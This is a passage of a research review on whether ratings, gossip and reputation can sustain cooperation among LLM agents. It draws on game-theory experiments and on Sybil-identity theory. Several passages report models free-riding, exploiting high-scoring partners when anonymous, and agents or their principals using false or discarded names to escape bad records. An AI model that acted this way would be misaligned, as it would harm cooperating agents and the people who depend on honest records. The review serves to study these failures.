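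The explanations models gave for their choices fit this account. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner weighed the 1 unit it would save by refusing against the 5 units it would lose in later rounds as a recipient, and chose to give. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, facing the same choice, overlooked the gossip, reasoned that its decision would not affect how later partners treated it, and refused.

GPT-4o Mini, by contrast, gave 96% of the time even when the last round was known in advance, so its giving is poor evidence that it gave to benefit from a good reputation. RepuNet's main results come from the same model, and its agents may have been responding more to the repeated mention of reputation than to the benefits of a good one. But RepuNet worked about as well with Qwen3 Plus and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so this may not explain the whole effect.

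Reasoning models also did more to enforce cooperation. They mostly posted criticism when a donor refused, while chat models mostly posted neutral comments. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused and never posted anything, the others gave it less and less as its record became known. Most models did better than a pair of agents that lied for each other.

Another test used a market in which sellers choose between high and low quality and buyers can decline to buy, although buyers still can't choose whom they meet. Gossip raised the agents' earnings there too. However, Zhu and colleagues compared gossip only with no gossip or with simpler signals. When Tewolde and colleagues compared several kinds of remedy, contracts and mediators worked best among capable models.

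### Universal refusal is stable too

In ALIGN's donation game, an agent that gives while everyone else refuses loses 1 unit each time and gets nothing back. If all the others ignore the gossip, a selfish agent should ignore it too. Universal refusal is therefore an equilibrium for any discount factor, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. The theory shows that gossip can sustain giving among selfish agents, but it doesn't predict that they will start giving.

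Most of the models did start giving, but results for Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Kimi-K2 varied widely between runs, as would be expected if some groups settled into giving and others into refusing.

Simulations also suggest that a population doesn't need altruists at the outset to learn to cooperate. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* simulates agents that adjust their strategies with experience. Under image scoring, agents that began by always refusing learned to help those with good reputations and refuse the rest. Agents could also reach each of the eight strategies from the same starting point. However, a language-model agent that has to decide from its prompt and a short history may not have time to learn this way.

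Hughes and colleagues (2025) modeled how people seek reputation in a complex public goods game, using reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Zhu and colleagues count this model, like RepuNet, among the approaches that build in some altruism, so it doesn't settle whether purely selfish agents would sustain contribution.

### Passing strategies on

Developers keep replacing their agents and are likely to copy the ones that do well. If free-riders do best, ratings would have to keep working as free-riders become more common. Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, simulated this copying with a donor game played by 12 agents, all running the same model.

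Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round, a donor decides how much to give up, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Before deciding, the donor sees how much the recipient gave in its previous turn as donor and to whom, how much that agent had given before, and so on for up to three steps. This is a record rather than a rating, but it lets the donor see, for instance, that the recipient gave little to an agent that had itself given little.

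After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents see the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations, GPT-4o agents became less cooperative, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no clear trend. Their wealth also differed greatly. Vallinder and Hughes plotted average holdings at the end of each generation on scales that went up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

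Claude's agents were more generous than GPT-4o's from the first generation, and their generosity was more likely to benefit them. In Claude's best run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Claude's agents apparently gave more to those who had given to others, so free-riders ended up poorer. GPT-4o's agents had the same information but did not use it well enough to stop free-riders from getting ahead.

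Even Claude's results varied considerably between runs, which suggests that a group's early choices can determine its outcome. When agents could also pay to punish each other, Claude agents cooperated even more, but agents using the other two models did not benefit.

According to Zhu and colleagues, it is hard to draw conclusions about self-interested agents from these results, because the agents had access to a central record of what others had done and played a game of fixed length. A purely selfish agent would never give in such a game, so Claude's cooperation must have come from something besides correct selfish reasoning, much as some people still contributed in a last round. For someone choosing which agents to deploy, that may be good news about one 2024 model, but it is a weak basis for expecting the same of other models, because two out of three did not become steadily more cooperative.

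### Small groups that know the rules

The experiments used language models released in 2024 and 2025, and the groups were small, with 20 agents in RepuNet, 12 in the donor game and nine in ALIGN's main test. The agents also knew much more about their situation than deployed agents would. ALIGN's prompts give them the costs and benefits, the discount factor and the fact that nobody will meet the same partner twice. The agents also learn from the prompts that everyone can read the messages and may act on them. A deployed agent would have to discover these things or rely on its principal to explain them.

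The prompts sometimes name the game as well. *In Search of Machine Normativity* criticises an experiment that told its agents they were in a public goods game, which a language model would probably recognise from its training data. RepuNet's first scenario and one of ALIGN's games also name the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner justified its gift in the donation game partly with a textbook term, calling it part of a "subgame perfect equilibrium". An agent like this might recognise and solve an exercise but miss the same problem in a dispute over a shared service credit. RepuNet's electricity scenario is some evidence against this worry, because it describes the dilemma in everyday language and ratings still had a large effect.

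Small changes to the game can change behaviour a great deal. Zhu and colleagues also ran a version of the donation game in which both agents in a pair decide at the same time whether to give, with the same costs and benefits but only five agents. With gossip and no known end to the game, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner again cooperated every time. But LLaMA 4 Maverick's cooperation rate fell from 94% in the donation game to 17% in this version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 60% to 23%.

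GPT-4o mini's baseline cooperation rate differed widely between two experiments. In this two-way game, it cooperated 91% of the time without gossip, although every agent had instructions to be selfish. In RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma without ratings or gossip, it cooperated 9% of the time, although half the agents were supposed to be altruists. The payoffs and rules differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a cooperation rate from one experiment is still a poor guide to what the same model will do in another.

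Finally, most of these tests use games in which agents can refuse to help one free-rider without harming anyone else, which is not possible in a public goods game. Vallinder and Hughes list public goods among their open questions. RepuNet's electricity programme comes closest to testing one, but its agents could only shun free-riders socially, not exclude them from the shared supply.

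## The case that ratings move AI agents only weakly

Tewolde and colleagues tested four ways of getting agents to contribute in a public goods game, and reputation did worst. Although every record was true and every name belonged to a single agent, groups using reputation captured only 10 to 17% of the possible gains from contributing, compared with 88% when agents could sign contracts. On this evidence, changing language-model agents' payoffs directly is a more reliable way to get them to contribute than publishing their records.

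### Four remedies for the same dilemmas

The benchmark, CoopEval, runs the same six models through four games. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Two of the games are the prisoner's dilemma described earlier and a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5 dollars. The cheaper seller takes most of the business, so each wants to undercut the other until both are at 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

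Every prompt told the agent to maximise its own points. Without a remedy, the recent models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time but free-rode in about 80% of public goods games.

Piedrahita and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games. In CoopEval, models that were not reasoning free-rode too. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced. Free-riding is the right choice for an agent that has to maximise its points in a single round. It is a mistake only if a remedy makes contributing earn more points and the agent still doesn't contribute.

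In the repetition condition, the same agents keep meeting, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the reputation condition, the chance is the same, but partners change at random and agents cannot refuse them. Each agent reads in its prompt that future partners will see its moves.

The other two remedies change the game itself. Under a contract, players transfer points depending on their moves. Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2 points. A lone defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Each player now gets 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

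A mediator plays for the agents that delegate to it, and it follows a rule that everyone can read. A good rule for the prisoner's dilemma is to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this rule, delegating is never worse than playing for oneself. The agents themselves propose the contracts and mediators and vote on them. A contract takes effect only if every player signs it.

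The simpler version of the reputation remedy lists each partner's last three rounds. The richer version adds the histories of that partner's opponents, and of those opponents' opponents, as an indented tree of moves and points.

A good record was worth having in either version, as long as partners responded to bad records. A player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1 point. If later partners defect in return during the three rounds the defection stays on record, the player can expect to lose 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95 points.

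The table gives average results on a scale where 0% means the agents earned what they would if everyone defected, and 100% means they earned what they would if everyone cooperated. The first column comes directly from Tewolde and colleagues, and the others are their average payoffs converted to the same scale.

| Remedy | All four games | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
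|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Reputation, richer records | 23% | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% |
| Reputation, simpler records | 32% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% |
| Repetition | 59% | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% |
| Mediator | 70% | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% |
| Contract | 80% | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% |

Both kinds of record did worse than every other remedy in all four games. They still helped a good deal in the trust game, but had no effect in the traveler's dilemma. Contracts had their largest lead in the public goods game, where 94% of the contracts the agents proposed made contributing at least as good as free-riding, whatever the others did.

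### What the agents made of the records

Ratings can sustain contribution only if contributors end up better off than free-riders, and in CoopEval's public goods game contributors apparently did not. An agent that never contributes gets at least 1 point a round. With the richer records, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged only 0.95, so it must have contributed and got back less than it gave up. Qwen3-30B, which often free-rode from the first round, averaged 1.15, the highest of the six.

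The agents did respond to bad records, defecting 80 to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history, which left little reason to earn a good record.

That comparison mixes the effect of having a history with the effect of having played longer, because all the agents lack a history in the first round and have one in every later round. If the agents became warier as they met free-riders, they would cooperate less in later rounds even with partners whose records were good. Separating the two effects would require introducing newcomers halfway through a game.

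Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their moves. Under reputation, 58% of the justifications mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other remedy. None mentioned returning a favour or punishing a bad turn, though agents occasionally gave those reasons when they kept meeting the same partners. Some uncertainty is reasonable when partners change every round, but a record is meant to reduce it, and people in the Hamburg experiment cooperated when they had a similar list of past decisions.

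The richer records did slightly worse in all four games, although they should have helped, because they can show that an agent refused to cooperate only with a known defector. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way the prompt presented it, hurt more than it helped. This is the weakest of the three findings. Most of the overall gap comes from the trust game, and when the researchers varied the length of the records and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the richer version did better in two of the five settings.

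In those variations, average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma with the simpler records fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the chance of another round rose from 70% to 90%. A good reputation is worth more when the game is likely to continue, so agents that cooperate for the sake of their reputation should have cooperated more and earned higher payoffs.

### Noticing a rating and caring about one's own

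Ratings can sustain contribution only if agents both treat others according to their ratings and behave better because others will judge them. *SODE* measured the two responses separately. Its agents played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against strangers whose public scores ranged from −5 to 5. In half the rounds, agents read in the prompt that future opponents would see their choice, and in the other half they read that it was anonymous.

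| Models | Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners over low-scoring ones | Extra cooperation when the choice is public |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 53 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Conventional | 37 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

The models clearly responded to their partner's score, but much less to their own. When their choice was anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against partners with a perfect score of 5 than against those with a 4, perhaps because the most trustworthy partners are the safest to exploit.

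The future opponents in this experiment never appeared, so an agent maximizing only its points in that one round had no reason to respond to them. All five models were also small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. But *SODE* suggests that the effect is weak partly because the models don't plan far ahead. In longer games against a fixed partner, one model, Qwen3-8B, often calculated only a single round's payoff in its reasoning traces. When the researchers added a one-sentence reminder to the prompt that the best move in one round may not bring the highest total score, the gap between the model's cooperation with generous and with exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. *SODE* does not report whether the same reminder makes models give more weight to their public score.

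Larger models also respond strongly to what others have done. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, sorted agents into two arbitrary groups and later let each agent divide 10 points between itself and two others. When the history showed that a member of the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and an outsider had been generous, 11 of 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider. First-hand experience like this is easier to act on than a reputation. But in another test, the agents learned that a member of their group had been caught cheating in a tournament. The cheating had not harmed them, yet 14 of the 15 models gave the cheater almost nothing.

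So it would be wrong to conclude that language models ignore reputations. Chen's experiment measured how agents treat someone with a bad reputation, a response that was already strong in *SODE*. It did not measure whether the prospect of a bad reputation keeps an agent from cheating.

### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Ratings can do little to change the behavior of a model that contributes out of habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, everyone risks losing what they have kept. The researchers varied that risk from zero to certainty.

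When the risk is below one half, the group does best if nobody contributes. At a risk of 10%, each player can expect to end with 36 units if everyone keeps everything, but only 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the target. When the risk is above one half, the group does better by reaching the target. Human groups in the original version of the game reached it in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

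Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every risk above zero. Four also paid at zero risk, when the money benefited nobody. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of that waste. Claude Haiku 4.5's payments at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, but it still paid about 20 units when the risk was only 10%. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model to go from paying little at low risk to paying a full share at high risk.

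In questions asked separately from the game, GPT-5.6 Luna and the Claude and Gemini models usually identified the more profitable strategy at each level of risk, but when playing they paid almost the same amount whether the risk was low or high.

This game had no ratings and no choice of partners, so it bears on reputation only indirectly. One of its results favours ratings. When Huynh and colleagues seated a model beside players that followed fixed rules, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, and the risk explained hardly any. The models responded to what others did and largely ignored the risk stated in the prompt, which should have mattered. The value of a good reputation depends on a similar number, the chance of meeting again. Models may ignore that number too, which would explain why raising it did not help in CoopEval.

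### Why the favourable experiments came out differently

In ALIGN, gossip brought most models close to full cooperation, and in RepuNet ratings had a similar effect. CoopEval differed from those experiments in several ways that could explain its different results.

One difference is that ALIGN's agents read messages in plain language, whereas CoopEval's agents read logs. Zhu and colleagues tested part of this difference by giving agents bare 1s and 0s. Cooperation fell, so words account for some of the cooperation in that game. But a log of moves and points carries more information than a single digit, and its meaning is plain, so the experiment doesn't show that a log would have failed there. No one has run the most direct test, which would be to add written judgements to CoopEval's logs.

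Knowing when the game will end also matters, but it can't explain this gap. In ALIGN, most models stopped giving once they knew which round would be the last. CoopEval's agents cooperated little even though they did not know this.

The value of a good reputation is a better candidate explanation. By the formula given earlier, an agent in ALIGN that keeps giving can expect about 198 units in total, while one that refuses saves 1 unit and loses that entire amount. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, a defector gains 1 point and loses about 2.

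Zhu and colleagues varied this incentive as well. When they lowered the value of the next round from 0.99 to 0.1 of the present one, which makes giving unprofitable, o4-mini's rate of giving fell from 98% to 1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's from 100% to zero. Those models were clearly responding to the value of a reputation. CoopEval's models did not respond that way to a higher chance of another round, but Tewolde and colleagues varied that chance over a much narrower range and always kept it high enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. They did not test a benefit of cooperation much larger than its cost.

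Zhu and colleagues also gave their agents a summary of the relevant game theory. To test whether the summary explained the cooperation, they ran the agents without it and concluded that it helped some of the weaker models but was not the main cause.

The choice of models is harder to rule out, because the two benchmarks have none in common. ALIGN's groups consisted of copies of a single model, apart from free-riders and liars added in some tests. CoopEval mixed six models, some of which defected from the start. Copies of one model are likely to interpret a record the same way and expect the same response to it, while a few free-riders in a mixed group can make the other agents more cautious. Running CoopEval's reputation game with copies of a single model, or ALIGN with a mixture, could show how much this matters.

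Finally, RepuNet's agents could drop bad partners, unlike CoopEval's. The power to refuse a partner can't be essential, since ALIGN's donors gave without it in the main game. It would probably help most in the public goods game, where withholding contributions from a free-rider also hurts the other contributors. None of these experiments compares the same records with and without the right to refuse, so the effect of refusal on language-model agents remains unmeasured.

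### Who collects the payments

Contracts did best in an experiment where software enforced them perfectly, using a complete record of every agent's actions to deduct any points owed. In an open network, an agent can refuse to pay or disappear unless it has left a deposit. Someone also has to establish who contributed before anyone can be charged for not contributing, and ratings are supposed to provide that same information.

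A mediator requires no payments, but agents have to trust it to follow its published rule and be willing to delegate to it. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the mediator was good. Tewolde and colleagues add that contracts also have limits, because some things lose their value when they change hands, and a payment cannot make up for them.

The experiment idealized reputation just as much, with software that kept true records at no cost and never confused one agent with another. CoopEval therefore compares how models respond to arrangements that already work, not how hard each would be to set up. Where one company runs the whole system, as in the example of the shared service credit, the company can observe every agent and charge each for what it uses, so the case for contracts is strong. Among strangers with no common authority, the comparison with contracts provides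 little evidence about what is feasible.

Repetition is the more serious rival to ratings because it also needs no enforcer. It scored 59%, against 32% at best for reputation. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users repeatedly switching to whichever models earned the most, the score under repetition rose to 99%. They could not run this simulation for reputation, where an agent's earnings depend on a whole changing population. The public goods payoffs are not encouraging, because the highest earner there was at first a free-rider, and users would have switched to it.

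Agents that are free to choose their partners could create repeated interactions themselves by staying with those who have treated them well. They would then need ratings mainly to decide whom to try first.

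## The case that free identities defeat ratings

An agent that wants to stay with good partners must first find them, and every candidate starts as a stranger. In the experiments described so far, the software fixed each agent's name, so no agent could escape a bad record by changing its name. In an open environment, Reid and colleagues' term for a setting with no central governing authority, a stranger may be an honest newcomer or a free-rider that has just changed its name.

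If the contributors in the four-player game welcome strangers at once, a free-rider can take 44 tokens, drop its name, join another group under a new one and take 44 again. Even if every record of its behaviour is accurate and public, the records don't help, because each belongs to a name no longer in use.

### Making newcomers wait

The obvious defence is probation. Suppose a newcomer has to play alone for *L* rounds, earning 20 tokens in each, before a group admits it. Cheating still gains 12 tokens at once, but the cheat comes back as a newcomer and loses 12 in each round of probation. With δ again standing for the chance that another round follows, cheating does not pay if

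$$12\,(\delta+\delta^2+\dots+\delta^L)\;\ge\;12$$

The table shows the expected losses when δ is 0.9.

| Rounds of probation | Gain from cheating | Cheat's loss | Honest newcomer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 | 20.5 | 22.8 |
| 3 | 12 | 29.3 | 32.5 |

Two rounds of probation are enough to deter cheating, but one is not, because the game may end before the cheat has served it. A trusted agent that always contributes can expect 320 tokens in total. An agent that cheats whenever a group lets it in can expect 326 with one round of probation and 289 with two.

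The last column shows the problem with probation, which is that an honest newcomer loses slightly more than a cheat does. The newcomer's probation starts immediately, whereas the cheat serves one only if the game continues, so the cheat's expected loss is always δ times the newcomer's. To deter a gain of *g*, a group therefore has to make every honest newcomer lose at least *g*/δ, which is 13.3 tokens here. A shorter but harsher probation would not change this, because as long as nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer, any penalty for one also applies to the other.

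Probation can also deter only so much theft. Even permanent exclusion costs a player only 108 tokens in expectation, so it won't deter an agent that could run off with more than that. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this problem. A good reputation brings an agent more business, which also gives it more to steal. The agent weighs its future income against what it could take now, minus the cost of getting back into business afterwards. That cost can be large even where names are free, because customers may take a long time to trust a new one. But this delay is a form of probation, and honest newcomers face it too.

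### Dues that no rule can abolish

Friedman and Resnick proved that any stable set of rules must put newcomers at a disadvantage of this kind. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the complete history of every name, and players can freely swap their name for a new one between rounds. After each round, a fixed share of players, α, leaves permanently, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Players also make occasional mistakes.

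The argument depends on these mistakes. If players never made them, everyone could threaten to stop cooperating permanently after a single defection by anybody, which would deter all players from defecting, whatever name they used. But if 10,000 players each defect by mistake once in every thousand moves, about ten do so each round, and the threat would end cooperation almost at once.

What does survive mistakes is a convention of paying dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is entitled to defect in return some of the time (about 58% of the time if a tenth of the players leave each round). Anyone who cheats and takes a new name has to pay again. When the population is large and mistakes are rare, players earn an average per round of

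$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

compared with 1 if everyone always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick show that no other equilibrium does noticeably better, provided that fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the loss is only about 5%, so free resets do not destroy cooperation in this model. Citing the paper to show that reputation is hopeless online overstates its result. But the loss rises to 14% if a quarter of the players leave each round, which is a concern for anyone planning a network of agents that each exist for one short job. Solitary probation is also more wasteful than dues. An honest newcomer on probation loses about 7% of what a trusted player can expect in the four-player game, and nobody else gains from it, while dues go to the established players.

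Feldman and Chuang reached a similar conclusion by studying which strategies survive in an evolving population. Players who help only those with good reputations can defeat whitewashers, but only if they rarely help strangers, and this lowers overall welfare. Friedman and Resnick give a real example, from a 1998 press report about an online support group for some 400 parents of premature babies. After an impostor deceived the group for months, members agreed to supply information so a coordinator could verify that they were real parents. Many stopped posting, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

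The theorem applies to names that are both free and replaceable, and Friedman and Resnick suggest keeping names free but making them permanent. An intermediary would issue each person a single pseudonym for each community, using a form of digital signature that keeps the intermediary from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Players would defect against anyone who used an ordinary name, and could then trust newcomers. The scheme depends on the intermediary knowing that it has not issued the same person two pseudonyms for one community. Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, which deter cheats but can shut out poorer players.

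### One party or many

Douceur modelled a network with no central authority to vouch for anyone, in which computers know each other only through the messages they exchange. The only way for two parties to prove that they are not one party using two names is to do something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same few seconds.

Computing puzzles give limited protection against false identities. A party with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred parties. If the puzzles aren't all sent at the same time, it can solve them one after another and pass as any number of parties.

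Letting accepted names vouch for new ones makes false names a bigger problem. Suppose a name needs three vouchers. A principal that gets three false names accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest participants run their checks at different times, even a principal with one weak machine can prove itself to three of them under one name, then to three others under the next. In a network of 900 honest participants, it could get 300 names accepted this way.

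Douceur proved these limits, but the usual conclusion, that a network without an authority cannot keep out Sybil identities, also depends on a judgement about real networks. Such a network could keep them out if all parties had nearly equal resources, everyone checked every name simultaneously, and each name needed more vouchers than there were cheats. Douceur argued that no large network can meet those conditions. The assumption of equal resources looks especially weak for AI agents, because some principals have a laptop and others have a data centre.

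*A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) plays down the harm a party can do by holding several names, on the grounds that the system will exclude any name that misbehaves and can safely keep those that behave well. Its one reservation is that such a party can have its opinion counted several times.

The four-player game partly supports this view. A principal that fills three of the four places can praise a free-rider three times. But it also has more reason to contribute. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the principal gets back 1.2 tokens for each one it puts in, and even a selfish principal would contribute.

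### Scores that false names can raise

In 2005 Cheng and Friedman worked out which formulas can discount the extra praise, and Loiseau's lectures on *Network Economics* (2016) set out their results. A reputation function turns the whole network of who trusts whom, and how much, into scores. Traupman calls the function symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves the scores unchanged, so that only the pattern of ratings counts. A plain average of everyone's ratings is symmetric, and so is PageRank, the formula Google's founders devised for ranking web pages by their links.

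No symmetric function can stop participants from improving their rank with false names unless it ranks everybody equally. A principal can forge a replica of the entire network, including its ratings, so that one name in the replica occupies the same position as the best-rated real agent. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it has to give both the same score. Cheng and Friedman also proved that the result holds when the cheat can add only one extra name.

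Asymmetric functions can do better because they score agents from the viewpoint of a particular participant. The max-flow method treats each rating as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, and scores an agent by how much trust can flow to it from that participant. If honest agents have extended 10 units of trust to a principal, none of its names can score above 10, however highly they rate each other. *Anduin* (2026) proposes a version for markets of AI agents in which a seller's score cannot exceed what the buyer has already paid to sellers it knows.

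Under max-flow, no false name can score higher than the principal could have scored honestly. The principal can still move up the ranking, for instance by withdrawing its ratings of rivals whose scores depend on them. PathRank, another asymmetric function, prevents gains in both score and rank.

These guarantees apply to each name's score, but a principal can profit from the total across its names. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that max-flow does not limit this total. A principal that has earned 10 units of trust can pass them on to a hundred false names, each of which then scores up to 10. If a score of 10 is enough to get a favour, the principal can collect a hundred favours after earning only enough trust for one.

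Researchers disagree about how far any formula can prevent this. Seuken and Parkes argued in 2011 that a principal can always get unlimited work out of the others if the formula has three reasonable properties: it credits any agent that a chain of reports links to the rater, ignores agents with no links, and does not depend on agents' names. Stannat and colleagues found that this result no longer holds once the costs and profits of the attack are properly defined, and Seuken and Parkes accepted the correction. But Stannat's team also proved new impossibility results under stronger assumptions about how scores respond to reports.

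They describe the underlying conflict as one between rewarding cooperation and resisting Sybil identities. To reward cooperation, a rating system has to raise an agent's score when it contributes. But because an agent can use false names to report contributions that never happened, a careful rater has to give less weight to reports from parties it doesn't know. An honest agent that has worked only for agents the rater doesn't know therefore gets little credit. Like probation, personal scores protect established agents by making newcomers wait.

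Other defences look for groups of names that have few links to the rest of the network. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), these methods assume that honest participants are well connected with each other, and attacks at the edges of the network can defeat some of them. In a new market of AI agents, nearly all participants may be at the edges, with few links to each other.

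### What can change behind an agent's name

The survey of wireless networks lists three properties that an identity may have: a node cannot easily change a persistent identity, nobody else can use a unique one, and distinct identities belong to different parties. All three are harder to guarantee for AI agents than for people. It is also harder to guarantee that the agent acting under a name today is the one that earned its ratings, which we usually take for granted with people.

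When one principal runs several copies, the assumption that agents are distinct fails, and the principal can get around probation as well as multiply ratings. Friedman and Resnick assume that a player uses one name at a time. A principal could register several names in advance and let them wait out probation together, so that it always has a trusted name to cheat with and then discard. If probation requires only waiting, the principal can take 44 tokens in every round. Probation deters it only if each name has to give something up.

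Restarting an agent under a new name breaks persistence. People can do this too, but Gatta and colleagues note that software can automate the creation and running of new identities. A principal could also discard only the agent's record and keep everything it has learned, including whom it has already exploited, by separating its memory from its name, much as Zhao and Zhao separated memory from the model.

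Spoofing breaks uniqueness because it lets more than one agent act under the same name. The impostor takes the gain while the name's owner serves the probation, so no length of probation deters spoofing. Since impostors can steal keys, raters also have to decide whether to believe an agent that blames a thief for bad behaviour under its name. Friedman and Resnick face the same choice over honest mistakes, and conclude that players have to punish them, since otherwise cheats would claim to have made a mistake.

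Selling a rated identity lets one agent use ratings that another earned. An early draft of ERC-8004, the Ethereum registry standard, makes this easy because each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer, and the owner can also replace the file that describes the agent.

However, a market in names can also do some good. Friedman and Resnick cite a model in which the chance to sell a name privately gives players a reason to behave well until they leave. In the four-player game with two rounds of probation, a trusted name saves an honest buyer 22.8 tokens. If it sells for more than 12, an agent about to leave gains more by keeping the name clean and selling it than by cheating in its last round. If names sell for less than 12, a cheat can buy one every round, ruin it and still make a profit. If an agent can steal far more than 12 tokens, cheats will outbid honest buyers.

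### A record belongs to a name, a disposition to a model

Unlike a person, an AI agent can keep its name and ratings while a developer changes its model or prompt, which mostly determine how willing it is to contribute. After such a change, past ratings no longer reliably predict what the agent will do. They may still deter its principal from cheating, because the principal stands to lose the business those ratings bring.

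*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) defines an agent as a model, stored information outside it, and a protocol that includes the task and the prompt format. Good performance by the model doesn't show that the agent's behaviour will survive a change of model, and the paper argues that no single measurement is enough to detect such a change. Instructions also matter, because the agents in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* lost their assigned persona without any change of model.

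Some habits do carry over, though. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) swapped models partway through a series of tasks and let the new model read the old one's history. In one online shopping test, a small Qwen model that took over from a larger one scored about 35 points better than it did on its own, closing most of the 50-point gap between them. When the larger model inherited the small one's history, it mentioned budgets and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the small model did. The old ratings may therefore provide some information about the new agent, but the experiment measured competence and did not test whether a willingness to contribute carries over in the same way.

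If one agent free-rides, other agents with the same model and similar instructions probably will too, even under names with clean records. This could make resets less useful to cheats, because raters who could verify what runs behind a new name would already know something about it. They could also shorten its probation. But if thousands of principals use the same model, its reputation is itself a shared resource. Each principal is tempted to free-ride because it bears only a small part of the damage its own agent does to that reputation.

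### Raters that forget

Most work on false ratings assumes that raters remember their own dealings. The functions that best resist Sybil identities use the rater's experience to decide whose reports to believe. In the model that Stannat and colleagues use, each agent keeps a history of its own dealings and adds what others tell it. An agent that starts every session with an empty memory cannot compare reports with its own experience, so it has to rely on a score that looks the same to everyone, which is the kind that false names can raise most easily. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements of how little it can take to raise such scores in live registries.

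An agent's own memory can't replace other agents' reports either. Loiseau compares the two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with random partners. If everyone can see a reliable public reputation, cooperation can last when the chance of another round is 0.5. If players remember only their own meetings, a cheat in a group of 20 faces the same victim once in 19 rounds on average, so the chance of another round has to be about 0.95 or more for cooperation to last. In a large network, an agent needs other agents' reports to learn about strangers and its own memory to judge those reports.

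A principal can fix this by storing the agent's history somewhere safe, which is much easier than proving who is behind a stranger's name. The rater then has to trust whoever holds that history.

### How eBay managed with cheap names

People can also get new names for free on the internet, and reputation still works there to some extent. In 2001, Friedman and Resnick pointed out that anyone could open a new email account and register again on eBay with a clean record. Yet sellers went out of their way to protect their ratings. One buyer reported that after an accidental mix-up, the seller refunded more than the purchase price and asked the buyer not to leave a negative comment. Two studies from that time found that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some kinds of product, but found no clear effect of positive comments.

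Part of the explanation is that newcomers had to accept worse terms than established traders. Sellers sent goods to established buyers immediately but might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic online, a trader with no reputation had to send a card first and hope that the other would reciprocate. The theory predicts customs like these, so eBay's success doesn't contradict it.

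The rest of the explanation is that names on large platforms are harder to replace than they look. Gatta and colleagues note that a central operator can suspend accounts, keep transaction histories, and ask for a verified means of payment or proof of identity. These measures are imperfect, but they make it harder to return under a new name. AI agents that trade on such a platform could rely on ratings about as much as people do, but an open registry has no operator to take these measures.

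Keeping up a false identity also takes a person some effort. Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath, who studied online communities, that by some accounts people can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". That limit matters much less with AI agents, which can keep up the personas themselves.

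## What ratings among deployed agents record

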